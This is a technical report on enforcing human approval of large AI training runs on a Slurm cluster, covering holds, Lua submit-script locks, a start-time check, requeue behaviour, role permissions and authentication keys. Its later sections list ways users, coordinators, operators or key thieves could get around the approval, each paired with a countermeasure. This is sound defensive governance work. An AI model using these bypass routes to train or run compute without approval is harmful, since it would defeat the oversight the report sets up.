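| Who places it | the job's owner or a coordinator with `scontrol hold`; an operator or administrator with `scontrol uhold` | an operator or administrator with `scontrol hold` |
| Who can lift it | the owner, a coordinator, an operator or an administrator | an operator or an administrator |
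| Reason shown in the queue | `JobHeldUser` | `JobHeldAdmin` |

Only an administrator hold can enforce approval. Coordinators can place only user holds, which the job's owner can release.

Ordinary users cannot release a job under an administrator hold. SchedMD's *Using scontrol top for many jobs leads to held job state* (2017) describes a user at HMS Research Computing who tried to move about 4,000 of their own jobs to the top of the queue. Some of the jobs ended up in the `JobHeldAdmin` state by mistake, and Slurm denied permission when the user tried to release one.

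### Which hold a plugin places

The job-submit script holds a large job by setting its priority to zero. Ana can release her own job if this places a user hold, but not if it places an administrator hold. SchedMD's plugin manual doesn't specify which kind it is.

*job_submit*, an old Slurm commit message, explains that a plugin can hold a job by setting its priority to zero, and that such jobs get an administrator hold so that the user can't release them.

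The newer source code appears to do the opposite. The function that validates a request first discards any nonzero priority an ordinary user has set, then runs the plugins. The function that creates the job starts by saving the request's priority as `user_submit_priority`. It records a user hold if both this variable and the job's priority are zero, and an administrator hold if only the job's priority is zero.

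The variable is meant to store what the user asked for. But if the plugins have already run, as Slurm's code suggests, it stores the zero set by the plugin instead. slurmctld then can't distinguish a job the plugin held from one Ana submitted on hold herself, so it puts a user hold on both.

This is a reading of the code, not a test result, and other versions may behave differently. Slurm has also confused the two holds before. In SchedMD's *Jobs are held with reason JobHeldAdmin instead of JobHeldUser* (2019), a user who submitted jobs on hold while releasing others found that the new ones had administrator holds. SchedMD fixed that bug in version 19.05.1. The company should therefore submit a flagged test job after every upgrade and look at the reason:

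```
squeue -j 48211 -o "%i %r"
```

A design that works with either answer is safer still. In the procedure below, the script places the first hold, a separate service replaces it with an administrator hold, and a rule in `slurm_job_modify` stops Ana from releasing the job before the replacement.

Returning an error code from the plugin does not hold the job. In *Make a job pending in the plugin*, a thread on SchedMD's users' mailing list, an administrator tried returning `ESLURM_JOB_PENDING` to make a job wait, but slurmctld rejected the job.

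### Preparing the cluster

Ana submits the planned run under the `runs` account, the `large` QOS and the `approved` partition. If she used `normal`, slurmctld would reject the job before an approver could look at it. The `large` QOS now sets the maximum size, and the hold makes each job wait until an approver decides on it, so the company can drop the reservation requirement from the partition and the QOS.

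The job-submit script currently skips jobs in `large`, so the company has to remove that exception. It should also make the script refuse large jobs that have no batch script, since the approver would have nothing to read:

```lua
if gpus > MAX_GPUS or hours > MAX_GPU_HOURS then
   if not job_desc.script then
      return refuse("Submit large jobs with sbatch.")
   end
   -- then mark the job and set its priority to 0, as before
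```

This also rejects large requests from Slurm Bridge, which come without a script. The company would need to approve those in Kubernetes or disallow them.

Next, the company creates an account for the approval service, here called `gate`, and makes it an operator:

```
sacctmgr modify user where name=gate set adminlevel=Operator
```

Operator is the lowest privilege level that can lift an administrator hold on any job. Slurm has no role that can only release jobs. According to the permissions table in the manual page, an operator can also change or requeue any user's job and create reservations.

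Finally, the company adds these lines to the job-submit file. The first part goes near the top, and the second at the start of `slurm_job_modify`:

```lua
local GATE_UID = 4100   -- numeric user ID of the approval service
local LOCKED = {"account", "partition", "qos", "reservation",
                "work_dir", "features", "req_nodes"}

-- At the start of slurm_job_modify:
local mark = job_rec.admin_comment or ""
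if string.find(mark, "NEEDS APPROVAL", 1, true)
      and modify_uid ~= GATE_UID then
   for _, field in ipairs(LOCKED) do
      if job_desc[field] ~= nil then
         return refuse("To change a large job, submit a new one.")
      end
   end
   if job_desc.priority ~= slurm.NO_VAL and job_desc.priority ~= 0 then
      return refuse("Only the approval service can release this job.")
   end
end
```

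Slurm releases a job by resetting its priority, so the last test covers releases. The rule applies to operators and administrators as well as to Ana. Ana can't remove the mark, and it stays on the job after its release, so the lock stays too.

### From submission to start

Ana runs `sbatch` and gets job number 48211. The job is over the thresholds, so the job-submit script flags it and puts it on hold.

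The service looks for newly marked jobs and strengthens the hold on each with a command such as `scontrol hold 48211`. Because `gate` is an operator, this places an administrator hold. The service must not use `uhold`, which would let Ana release the job.

An outside program can manage Slurm jobs this way. Jakobsche, Simsek and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy Loop for Dynamic HPC Job Time Limit Adjustment*, built one that checked the queue every 20 seconds and used `scontrol` to change the time limits of running jobs so that they could save their progress before they ended. They tested it with 773 synthetic jobs on a 20-node research cluster, partly because they thought testing on a production system would be too disruptive. Their program ran on the login node, but the approval service should have its own machine because anyone who takes over `gate` can release any job. SchedMD warns that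 calling `scontrol` in loops can slow slurmctld or even make it unavailable, so checking every 20 seconds is better than checking constantly.

**Recording a decision.** The service collects the job's details and its batch script, which an operator can print with `scontrol write batch_script 48211 -`. This prints the copy that slurmctld will run, not the file in Ana's directory. The approver, Maya, reads it with the training plan, and the outside system stores something like this:

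```
approval         0147
job              48211
submitter        ana
approver         maya
account, QOS     runs, large
nodes, GPUs      256, 2048
time limit       30-00:00:00
directory        /approved/0147
script hash      (fingerprint of the batch script)
program hash     (fingerprint of train_model)
start by         2026-11-16
```

The system has to confirm that Maya and Ana are different people. Because one person may have several logins, it should look up both user names in the company's staff directory rather than just compare them.

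The batch script may not contain all the settings, because a training program can also read them from Ana's environment variables, which slurmctld stores beside the script. The simplest fix is to require the script to set every variable the program uses. If the company stores job scripts and environments in its accounting database, slurmctld also hashes each one at submission, and the company can use the hashes to check them later.

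**Releasing the job.** Before releasing a job, the service rereads its details and compares them with the record, because a held job can still change. An early version of Slurm blocked all changes to held jobs, until Eckert's *Permit held job to be modified* traced the block to a check for a priority of zero and removed it. The lock in `slurm_job_modify` covers the most important fields, and the comparison catches changes that the lock missed.

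If everything matches, the service runs:

```
scontrol release 48211
```

The service should release a job by its number or its SLUID. The release command also accepts `jobname=`, but that tries to release every job with the name, so it could release a second job called `train` along with the approved one. The service also shouldn't release a job by setting its priority, such as with `priority=1000`, because a priority set by an operator stays fixed and Slurm's usual priority calculation no longer applies to the job.

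**Checking the job at the start.** The released job may wait days for 256 free nodes. When slurmctld finds them, it can run a script called `PrologSlurmctld` on the controller's machine before the job begins. The company can use the script to compare the job with its approval:

```
#!/bin/sh
# Exit code 0 lets the job start. Anything else stops it.
if /opt/gate/check "$SLURM_JOB_ID"; then exit 0; fi
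exit 1
```

The script runs for every job on the cluster. The company's own program, `check`, lets small jobs pass and looks for an approval for the others. `check` should measure each job's size instead of relying on the mark, so that it also catches jobs the submit script miscounted.

`check` should measure a job's size by counting the GPUs that slurmctld has allocated. SchedMD notes that once a job is no longer waiting, slurmctld reports zero for some fields of the original request, including the minimum number of nodes. If `check` read that field, it would treat the planned run as a job on zero nodes and let it start.

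A script on the controller may not be able to read the training program, so the fingerprint check should run in the node prolog, on the job's own nodes. The file could still change after passing the check, either before `srun` launches it or before a later step in the same job. At approval, the service should therefore copy the program and its settings to a directory that only the service can write to, such as `/approved/0147`, and the batch script should start the program from there.

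The node prolog is a poor place for the other checks. Slurm normally takes a node out of service when its prolog fails, so a job with a wrong time limit could remove 256 healthy machines from the cluster. Sites that rely on the prolog should run Slurm 26.05 or later, in which slurmctld rejects untrusted messages reporting that a prolog has finished.

Slurm's accounting database records the job under its number, and the outside system records the approval. Once a day, a program should list every job over the thresholds and check for its approval. It should run `sacct` with `--duplicates`, because a requeued job has several entries. According to SchedMD, Slurm also includes `admin_comment` in the records it sends to Kafka from version 26.05, so the Kafka copy, which is outside the administrators' control, shows which jobs the script marked.

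### What happens if a step fails

| Step | Failure | Effect on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | the submit script stops with an error | blocked: slurmctld refuses it |
| Flagging | the submit script undercounts the GPUs | enters the queue without a hold, then blocked by the start check |
| Stronger hold | the service is down | blocked: the first hold remains, and the lock stops Ana from lifting it |
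| Decision | nobody decides, or the outside system is down | blocked: it stays on hold |
| Decision | the system accepts Ana's second login as the approver | let through, and nothing later stops it |
| Release | the command fails | blocked: it stays on hold |
| Release | the service releases the wrong job | blocked by the start check |
| Start check | `check` crashes or can't read the approvals | blocked, along with every other job on the cluster |
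| Start check | somebody removes `PrologSlurmctld` from `slurm.conf` | let through if the job has been released or was never held |
| Record | the database or Kafka is unavailable | let through: the job runs, and its record is late or missing |

Most failures block the job, which is what an approval rule needs. Failures do the most harm at the start check, where a fault in one small program stops all new work. Keeping the approvals in a local file on the controller, as the submit script already does, makes such a fault less likely.

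If somebody removes the start check, Slurm reports no error and the rest of the procedure looks normal. The company can detect this with a daily test. It configures `check` to require approval for jobs of any size from a test user, then submits an unapproved one-GPU job as that user. If the job runs, the check is missing.

When `PrologSlurmctld` fails, slurmctld requeues the job, which could then start and fail repeatedly. To prevent this, `check` can request a hold from the service before exiting. A hold doesn't stop a job that has already started, but it takes effect if the job returns to the queue. Before version 25.11.5, a failed `PrologSlurmctld` could also trigger the requeue twice and leave extra records in the database, according to SchedMD's release notes, *slurm-25-11-5-1*. On older versions, the daily comparison may therefore find more starts than actually happened.

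The service can withdraw an approval with the same kind of hold. A hold on a running job lets the run continue but prevents it from restarting after a hardware fault. To stop the run at once, the service can use `scontrol requeuehold`, which puts the job back in the queue on hold.

### Making an approval expire

Maya's approval requires the run to start by 16 November. The start check can enforce this, but Slurm also has a deadline setting that only an operator or administrator can change:

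```
scontrol update jobid=48211 deadline=2026-12-16
```

Slurm removes a job from the queue once it can no longer finish by its deadline. With a 30-day time limit, job 48211 has to start by 16 November. But after a requeue, the 30-day limit would no longer fit before the deadline, as in a reservation, and Slurm could remove an approved run. The date in the approval record is easier to work with because `check` can apply it to the first start only.

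### Changing an approved job

Without the rules in `slurm_job_modify`, Ana could change a good deal about her own job while it waits, and less once it runs:

| Property | While the job waits | While the job runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | she can raise or lower it | she can only lower it |
| Number of nodes | she can raise or lower it | she can only give nodes up |
| Licences | she can change them | only an operator or administrator can |
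| Working directory | she can change it | nobody can |
| Account, partition and QOS | she can move the job | most changes are no longer possible |

Site limits still apply to her changes. Operators and administrators can modify any job without these restrictions.

The lock blocks changes to the working directory after approval because the script at the start of this report launches `./train_model`, and `./` means "in the working directory". If Ana changed that directory after Maya's decision, the same script would run a different program. Starting the program by its full path in `/approved/0147` also removes this problem. The lock also covers `features` and `req_nodes`, which determine the machines a job can use. On a cluster with two generations of GPU, changing them could move the run to the faster GPUs, where the same number of GPU-hours would train a more powerful model.

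`slurm_job_modify` receives the requested change but not the other changes that result from it. According to SchedMD's *slurm-25-11-1-1*, changing a job's QOS replaces its time limit with that of the new QOS, unless the same command sets another one. Suppose Ana has approval for a 10-day run on 2,048 GPUs in its own QOS, and she moves the job to `large`. The time limit becomes 30 days, and the run grows from 491,520 GPU-hours to 1,474,560. The request contains only a new QOS, so a rule that checks the time limit would not refuse it, and the lock therefore includes `qos`.

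According to the manual page, however, a waiting job keeps its time limit when an administrator changes its QOS, even if that limit breaks the new QOS's rules. The service should set the time limit explicitly when it moves a job, whichever behavior applies to the company's version of Slurm.

According to SchedMD, field names in the Lua interface occasionally change between versions. An outdated name behaves like a misspelled one, so the lock would stop protecting that field without any error. After each upgrade, the company should check the lock by trying to change every locked field on a test job.

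A job's owner can use `scontrol requeue` to send a batch job back to the queue, even after it has finished, as long as slurmctld still has its record. The lock in `slurm_job_modify` probably won't stop this, because SchedMD describes that function as handling modifications and a requeue is a separate command. Ana could therefore run the whole job again on the same approval. To prevent this, `check` should add up the GPU-hours from the job's earlier starts, or the run should have its own `NoDecay` budget.

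Slurm also has code that lets one job add its resources to another. The request names the other job in its `dependency` field, so the submit script can detect and refuse it. Without that check, a run could grow after its approval by absorbing smaller jobs.

### Extending a running job

Only an operator or administrator can raise the time limit of a running job. The manual page gives no reason, but an obvious one is the effect on other users, because Slurm uses the time limits of running jobs to plan when waiting jobs will start. When Jakobsche and colleagues extended 109 jobs so that each could save its progress once more, the whole workload took 1.6% longer, and the average wait, weighted by job size, rose by 1.5%.

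An extension also adds GPU-hours that nobody approved. One more day on 256 nodes adds 49,152 GPU-hours, almost enough to require its own approval. The time-limit rule in `slurm_job_modify` rejects extensions from everyone, including the service. If the company wants to allow extensions, it should exempt `gate` from that rule and have the service extend a job only after Maya has approved the new total. A tool like the one Jakobsche and colleagues built would have to send its requests through the service.

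### The fix in version 25.11.5

According to the release notes for version 25.11.5, slurmctld again enforces accounting limits when somebody changes a job's QOS, association or partition. This implies that on earlier versions, a job could pass the limit checks and then be moved to a QOS, association or partition where it would have failed them.

The gap matters most for limits that slurmctld applies only at submission, such as `MaxWallDurationPerJob`. Suppose Ana submits a 30-day job under an account that allows 30 days, then moves it to the `language` account, which allows only four days. If slurmctld doesn't repeat the check, the job can keep its 30-day limit. Limits on GPU counts are less affected because slurmctld usually checks them again when it considers starting the job.

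The fix helps only if `AccountingStorageEnforce` includes `limits`, and it may not affect operators and administrators, whom Slurm normally allows to exceed limits. A company on an older version can refuse all changes of account, QOS and partition in `slurm_job_modify`. The lock above already does this for large jobs, and removing its test for the mark would extend it to every job.

### No release that needs two people

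Slurm has no setting that requires two people to release a job. A single operator or administrator can lift any hold, including one on their own job, with one command. If Ana were an operator, Slurm's hold feature would not stop her from approving the planned run herself.

Only the outside system therefore enforces the second person's approval. Slurm's commands and permissions don't refer to Maya, and slurmctld receives the release from `gate`, whoever made the decision. If the service has a bug or somebody else gains control of it, slurmctld will accept a release that nobody approved.

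The company can enforce Maya's decision more strongly by having her sign each approval with a cryptographic key that the service doesn't have. The `check` program then verifies the signature before the job starts. A job released through `gate` without a valid signature would leave its hold but fail this check.

The start check (`check`) also enforces the rule against operators, who can change jobs but can't edit `slurm.conf` or the check unless they have other access to the controller's machine. If an operator got around the lock and released a job directly, `check` would still block it. An administrator with root on that machine can replace both `check` and the key it uses to verify signatures.

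## One training run is many jobs

Job 48211, which Maya approved, asked for 256 nodes for 30 days. A team is more likely to train in a series of shorter jobs. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, and the next job loads the newest one and continues. If the company capped approved jobs at 48 hours, the run would become 15 jobs of 98,304 GPU-hours each. Shorter jobs are also easier to schedule, because at least five 48-hour jobs could finish before the maintenance booking that would block the 30-day job.

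Maya decides whether to approve a run, but Slurm has no record for a run. It holds, limits and releases jobs, so the company has to recognise when a new job belongs to a run it has already approved.

### How often a large run stops

Time limits account for 14 of the planned run's restarts, and hardware faults will add more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or to change the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to hardware.

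If faults rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, the planned run would have about 30 unexpected stops in 30 days. An older Meta report, *OPT* (2022), describes a higher failure rate on 992 GPUs, with at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. At that rate, the planned run would stop more than 100 times. Both figures are old, so the company should measure the rate on its own cluster.

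The margin an approval needs depends on how often the run stops. Suppose each stop takes an hour, half to repeat lost work and half to restart. Thirty stops would use 61,440 GPU-hours, about 4% of the run, which fits in the 5% margin suggested earlier. A hundred stops would use 14%.

### What identity each restart keeps

By default, Slurm ends the whole job if one of its nodes fails, according to SchedMD's *sbatch*, the manual page for the submission command. What happens next depends on how the team set up the run:

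| How the run continues | Job number | SLUID | Does the job-submit script check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm requeues the job | same | new | probably not |
| the team submits another job | new | new | yes |
| the next job in an array starts | its own, plus the array's | its own | once, for the whole array |
| `srun` launches the program again inside the job | same | same | no |

Slurm can requeue a job after a fault if the user chose `--requeue` or the cluster requeues jobs by default. The batch script then starts again from the first line, so it has to find the latest checkpoint itself. By default, Slurm waits two minutes before considering a requeued job again (Auble and Wickberg, 2025, *Slurm Community Birds-of-a-Feather SC'25*).

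The company can't ensure that every restart is a new submission just by requiring `--no-requeue`, because the site setting `ForceRequeueOnFail` can override that option. According to SchedMD, Slurm 26.05 and later can also requeue jobs submitted with `--no-requeue` when nodes fail while powering up, if the site has set `requeue_on_resume_failure`.

A requeue also resets the job's submission time in the accounting records. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that reads these records, lists a `Restarts` field that counts the requeues. It also lists a `FailedNode` field that names the node whose failure ended the job, so a program can distinguish a hardware fault from a crash.

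**Arrays.** A job array suits a long run, because one command can submit all 15 jobs:

```
sbatch --array=0-14%1 --time=2-00:00:00 train.sh
```

The `%1` lets only one job in the array run at a time. SchedMD's *Job Array Support* explains that running `scontrol release` with the array's number releases every job in it, while `48300_3` refers only to job 3 of array 48300. One decision can therefore cover the whole series. Each job still counts separately toward limits such as `MaxSubmitJobs`.

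The earlier advice was to refuse GPU arrays until the job-submit script could add up their jobs. This function counts them:

```lua
-- Count the jobs in text such as "0-14%1"; nil if the count is unclear.
local function array_jobs(text)
   if text == nil then return 1 end
   local total = 0
   local list = string.gsub(text, "%%%d+$", "")
   for item in string.gmatch(list, "[^,]+") do
      local first, last, step =
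         string.match(item, "^(%d+)%-(%d+):?(%d*)$")
      if first then
         step = tonumber(step) or 1
         total = total + math.floor((last - first) / step) + 1
      elseif string.match(item, "^%d+$") then
         total = total + 1
      else
         return nil
      end
   end
   return total
end
```

In `slurm_job_submit`, the line that calculates `hours` then becomes:

```lua
local jobs = array_jobs(job_desc.array_inx)
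if not jobs then return refuse("Write the array as a plain list.") end
local hours = gpus * minutes / 60 * jobs
```

An array of thirty 512-GPU jobs lasting four days each now counts as 1,474,560 GPU-hours, so the script holds it for approval. The same thirty jobs would still pass the check if submitted separately.

**Steps.** With the `--no-kill` option, a job continues after losing a node, and the team can launch new steps on the remaining nodes without queueing again. A run can therefore restart many times under one job number and one SLUID, with the restarts appearing only in the step records.

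### What the SLUID adds

According to Auble and Wickberg's slides, `sacct` could already print a job's SLUID in Slurm 24.11. In 25.11, Slurm began using the SLUID instead of the job number to manage jobs internally.

According to SchedMD's *sluid.h*, a SLUID is a 64-bit number with 12 bits for the cluster, 42 for the time in milliseconds and 10 for a sequence number. SLUIDs from one cluster therefore sort by creation time. slurmdbd gives each cluster its own code, so two clusters that share a database can't produce the same SLUID. Slurm can also convert a SLUID into a UUID, a standard format that an outside approval system is likely to accept.

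None of this links the jobs of a run. Version 26.05 has a second field, `OriginalSLUID`, but in a test file from NVIDIA (2026), it keeps its value only when a job changes size. Both fields get a new value after a requeue, so the company has to supply its own number for the run.

Sites on older versions can identify each start by its job number and start time, both of which Auble and Wickberg say outside systems need to track. According to SchedMD's *Changes in Slurm 23.11.11*, versions before 23.11.11 could merge a requeued job's records under one SLUID if all its nodes failed at once.

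### Expedited requeue

In an ordinary requeue, the healthy nodes may go to another job during the two-minute delay, and a 256-node run then has to wait for 256 free nodes again. Expedited requeue, the 25.11 feature for quick restarts, prevents this. Users request it with `sbatch --requeue=expedite`, if the site has enabled it. (Jacobsen puts the switch, `enable_expedited_requeue`, under `SlurmctldParameters`, as do SchedMD's tests. Auble and Wickberg's earlier slides put it under `SchedulerParameters`.)

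The fast restart happens when a node fails, or when the batch script returns an error and the epilog also fails on at least one node. The epilog is the site's clean-up script, which can test the hardware after a job. According to SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, the job can then restart immediately with the highest priority on the cluster, and Slurm keeps the job's previous nodes free from other work.

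If the script fails but every epilog succeeds, Slurm attributes the failure to the job. In SchedMD's test file for the feature, Slurm requeues such a job on hold. On the example cluster, the lock in `slurm_job_modify` stops Ana from releasing the job, so the approval service has to do it.

Jacobsen advised sites to consider limiting the option through `job_submit.lua`, and to combine it with preemption so that replacement nodes are available at once. The slides don't give a reason for the limit, but an obvious one is that anyone who can use the option gets top priority after a fault. A program that leaves nodes in a bad state might also return to the front of the queue and put more nodes out of service each time. The company should allow the option only for jobs in the approved tier.

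The test file raises a more serious question for approval. It lists the behavior SchedMD expects, including a new time limit (the original minus the time already used, plus some slack) and a restart that accounting limits do not block, but it marks both as untested.

The shorter time limit would help, because an ordinary requeue gives a 48-hour job another full 48 hours. But if accounting limits don't apply, a job may restart even after its budget runs out or the company cuts the budget to withdraw approval. The company can test this by submitting a small expedited job in a test QOS, cutting that QOS's budget and marking the job's node as down. It should repeat the test with an administrator hold, which top priority might also override. Until it has the results, cancelling the job is the safe way to withdraw approval.

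According to SchedMD, Slurm 25.11.3 fixed a related bug that requeued expedited jobs even after they had succeeded. Those jobs were put on hold, so a service that released every held job in an approved run would have rerun jobs that had already finished.

### Three ways to approve the run

**A reservation** covers any number of jobs and restarts between its two dates, but it fails when the run falls behind schedule. If faults delay the run by three hours over the month, only 45 hours remain when the fifteenth job is due to start. A 48-hour job doesn't fit, so with two days of training left, 2,048 GPUs sit idle until somebody steps in.

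A QOS with a fixed total budget limits how much compute the work uses, however long it takes. It needs the `NoDecay` flag. With shorter jobs, a requeued job is less likely to exceed the remaining budget, because `safe` requires that budget to cover only 48 hours at a time.

The budget counts GPU-hours whether or not they produced useful training. If a bug ruins two days of training, the run stops two days short, and Maya has to decide whether to add 98,304 GPU-hours. A different program submitted under the same QOS would draw on the same budget, so the start check is still necessary. According to SchedMD, `PrologSlurmctld` has received the QOS name since version 25.11, one release before the node prolog did.

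Of the three, only an approval number on every job can follow a run across accounts, partitions and clusters. The `comment` field can hold the number, but Slurm stores comments in the database only if `AccountingStoreFlags` includes `job_comment`, and `sacctmgr modify job` can change them later. The job-submit script should therefore copy the number into `admin_comment`.

Slurm can also group jobs from different accounts under a label called a workload characterization key, or `wckey`. According to SchedMD, users can't run jobs under a key they don't have access to if `AccountingStorageEnforce` includes `wckeys`. The command `sacct --wckeys=run-0147 --allusers` lists the run's jobs for any period the company chooses.

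A number identifies a run but doesn't cap its GPU-hours. Ana can put 0147 on an unrelated job, or leave it off a 512-GPU job that needs no approval. The company's service also has to keep a running total of GPU-hours. If it counts them only when jobs end, several jobs could start against the same remaining balance, so it should deduct each job's full request on release and return any unused hours afterward.

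For the planned run, the QOS is the best control and the number is the best label. The company needs the number mainly for the small jobs around the run, such as tests and evaluations, which should run under `normal`. A reservation can leave nodes idle, so it is worth using only if the run must start on a certain date.

### Caps on combined use

These methods cover runs that somebody has declared. For undeclared runs, the company depends on its caps, and a per-job cap doesn't limit total use. If the 512-GPU cap were the only limit, sixteen jobs of that size would fill the example cluster.

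Limits on combined use narrow this gap. The company can set three of them on the everyday tier:

```
sacctmgr modify qos normal set \
   MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=512 \
   MaxTRESPerAccount=gres/gpu=1024 \
   GrpTRES=gres/gpu=6144
```

The account limit also has to move to the QOS, because the QOS's new `GrpTRES` value can override the one on the `language` account.

| Who shares the cap | What still gets through | What it costs ordinary research |
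|---|---|---|
| one user: 512 GPUs | four colleagues can use 2,048 GPUs between them, if they work under two accounts | somebody comparing 40 settings on 16 GPUs each can't run them all at once |
| one account: 1,024 GPUs | the planned run, in 60 days instead of 30 | a team of 20 shares 1,024 GPUs even when the rest of the cluster is idle |
| everyone in `normal`: 6,144 GPUs | six teams can each use their full share | a quarter of the cluster is idle whenever no approved run needs it |

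Tightening the caps until nobody could exceed the threshold would restrict users much more. Keeping every user below 50,000 GPU-hours in 30 days would require a cap of 69 GPUs per user, fewer than nine nodes, and doing so over a year would require a cap of five GPUs. The company's rule deliberately lets people use 512 GPUs for a few days without asking, and either cap would end that.

The caps therefore only limit how fast an undeclared run can go, so the company has to find such runs another way. A weekly report can add up GPU-hours by user, job name and working directory, all of which `sacct` records. The company should ask about any total over 50,000 rather than penalize it automatically, because a series of unrelated experiments can produce the same total.

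### How many decisions one run needs

The planned run would start about 45 times, for 15 planned jobs and about 30 restarts after faults. Four such runs would fill the cluster and produce about 180 starts a month, or six a day, including nights and weekends. If each restart waited four hours for Maya's approval, the run would take about a week longer. Nearly all the requests would be identical to the one before, so she would probably stop reading them.

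Meta's automation handled all but three of the 466 interruptions in 54 days, and those three needed significant manual intervention. A rule that requires a person to approve every restart would bring back the manual work that automation had mostly removed.

Maya can instead approve the run once, with a record like this:

```
approval         0147
QOS              run-0147
nodes, GPUs      256, 2048 at most
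time limit       2-00:00:00 per job
total            1548288 GPU-hours (the plan plus 5%)
jobs             48211, 48340, ... (added by the service)
```

If a new or restarted job passes the same comparisons as job 48211 and enough GPU-hours remain, the service then releases it without asking her. The limit is on total GPU-hours because a limit of 15 jobs would let the run use almost twice the planned GPU-hours if every job failed near its end and Slurm requeued it for another 48 hours.

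Maya should still decide on requests for more GPU-hours or a different program. Some of Meta's 47 planned interruptions were for changes to the configuration or data, and a new dataset can alter the model more than another day of training would. The record should therefore also name the data, and the service should send her any change to the data.

Repeated crashes also need human review, though usually by an engineer. If a job restarts three times in a day and `FailedNode` is blank each time, the hardware is probably not at fault, and the service should stop releasing the job until someone has looked at it.

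## Who can lift a limit, and what recent security flaws showed

The approval service's account is a Slurm operator, so it can lift the hold on Ana's run, as can any other operator. Slurm's limits and holds restrict only people below a certain privilege level. How far the company can rely on them depends on how many people have higher privileges and whether Slurm stops everyone else from gaining them.

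### What each role may do

Slurm stores the ranks of coordinator, operator and administrator in the accounting database, so a site without slurmdbd can't appoint any. SlurmUser and root have their powers automatically. This table combines the permissions that SchedMD lists for `scontrol` with those for the accounting database:

| Role | Jobs | Limits | Holds | Reservations | Job records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
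| Ordinary user | change or requeue their own | none | place or lift user holds on their own jobs | use those open to them | edit the comment on their own jobs |
| Coordinator | change, requeue or suspend any in their account | change those in their account, up to the parent's limit | place or lift user holds in their account | same as an ordinary user | same as an ordinary user |
| Operator | change or requeue any, and read its batch script | change any in the database | place or lift any | create, change or delete any | repair jobs with no recorded end |
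| Administrator | same as an operator | also change partition limits | same as an operator | same as an operator | also change a finished job's GPU count |
| SlurmUser | also get login tokens in other users' names | same as an administrator | same as an administrator | also use any reservation | same as an administrator |
| root | same as SlurmUser, and can start programs without Slurm | same as an administrator | same as an administrator | same as SlurmUser | on the database's machine, change anything |

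The biggest increase in privileges is from coordinator to operator. According to SchedMD, operators have the same database rights as administrators and can appoint more operators. An operator can therefore raise any account limit and give anybody access to the `large` QOS. Administrators can also control slurmctld, for example by changing partitions or shutting it down. For an approval rule, appointing an operator is almost as serious as appointing an administrator.

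The permissions table and the user permissions page both list creating reservations among operators' permissions, but the reservation guide does not, so the company should assume operators can create them.

A coordinator is a poor choice of approver because they can change Ana's waiting job but can't print its batch script. Slurm shows the script only to the job's owner, operators and administrators.

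Coordinators can also create sub-accounts, which may let them exceed the cap of 1,024 GPUs per account that the company set with `MaxTRESPerAccount` on the `normal` QOS. If slurmctld counts each sub-account separately, each new one could use another 1,024 GPUs. The company can test this with two small sub-accounts, or choose not to appoint coordinators.

Coordinators have less freedom with `TresDecayHalfLife`, a setting described in the current `sacctmgr` manual page. It controls how fast the usage counted against a `GrpTRESMins` budget decays. According to SchedMD, coordinators may lengthen a half-life that an account above theirs has set, but they may not shorten or remove it. A value of 0 stops the decay, which gives an account a budget that doesn't refill, without a separate QOS or any change to fair-share priorities. The company should check that its version of Slurm has this setting.

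### Which role can defeat each requirement

For each of the five requirements, this table gives the lowest role that can defeat it with its normal rights, and the part of the company's procedure that limits the damage:

| Requirement | Lowest role | How | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every large run meets the check | ordinary user | splits the run into jobs below the thresholds | caps on combined use, and the weekly report |
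| Someone other than the submitter decides | coordinator, if the limit is on their own account; otherwise operator | raises the limit, or lifts the hold on their own job | Maya's signature, which `check` verifies at the start |
| What runs matches what was approved | ordinary user | starts another program inside the approved job | step records, which reveal it afterward |
| Later changes need fresh approval | ordinary user | requeues a finished job to run it again | `check`, if it counts the GPU-hours of earlier starts |
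| Nobody can quietly alter the record | administrator | changes the GPU count of a finished job | a copy that administrators can't edit |

A user with no special privileges can defeat three of the requirements, so it is not enough for the company to choose trustworthy administrators, and the additional checks matter at every rank.

Slurm rank is separate from access to the machines. A Slurm administrator without write access to the controller's files can't edit the job-submit script or remove `PrologSlurmctld`, so large jobs still need Maya's signature to start.

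Administrators can use `scontrol takeover` to move control of the cluster to a backup controller. If that machine has an old configuration or no copy of `check`, large jobs could start without approval. The company should install the same files on every backup controller, then run its daily test there after a planned takeover.

Anyone with root access to the controller's machine can still replace these checks. Slurm cannot prevent this, so the company has to restrict who has that access.

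### How Slurm decides who is asking

Every permission in the first table depends on slurmctld identifying who sent a request. By default, Slurm uses MUNGE, a separate authentication program, according to SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide*. When Ana runs `sbatch`, the command requests a credential from munged, the MUNGE service on her machine. munged gets her numeric user ID from the operating system and puts it in a credential protected with a secret key. slurmctld passes the credential to munged on its own machine, which checks it with the same key and returns her ID. Slurm then looks up her rank.

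Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had a built-in method called `auth/slurm`. It works on the same principle, but slurmctld, slurmdbd and slurmd create and check the credentials themselves. Login machines that run none of these need a small program called sackd.

Both methods require the same secret key on every machine in the cluster, according to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*. The example cluster therefore holds at least 1,027 copies, one on each of the 1,024 nodes, the controller, the database machine and at least one login machine. Because the same key creates and checks credentials, any machine that can verify Ana's identity can also create a credential in her name or an administrator's.

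The key therefore needs as much protection as root access on the controller. SchedMD tells sites to make the key file readable only by the `munge` user, or by SlurmUser with `auth/slurm`, but anyone with root on a machine can read every file on it. If the company gives researchers root on a compute node, perhaps so that they can install drivers, it also lets them claim any privilege level in Slurm.

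Maya signs with a private key that is separate from the cluster's shared key. `check` needs only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Someone who copied the shared key could pose as `gate` and release a job, but the job would still fail the start check.

Programs that use slurmrestd can identify themselves with signed tokens instead. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* tells sites to put the signing key on the controller and the slurmdbd machine, which leaves it on far fewer machines than the cluster's shared key. Root and SlurmUser can issue a token in another user's name. A token can last forever, but SchedMD recommends the shortest practical lifetime. If the approval service uses tokens, the company should keep them short-lived and renew them often, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

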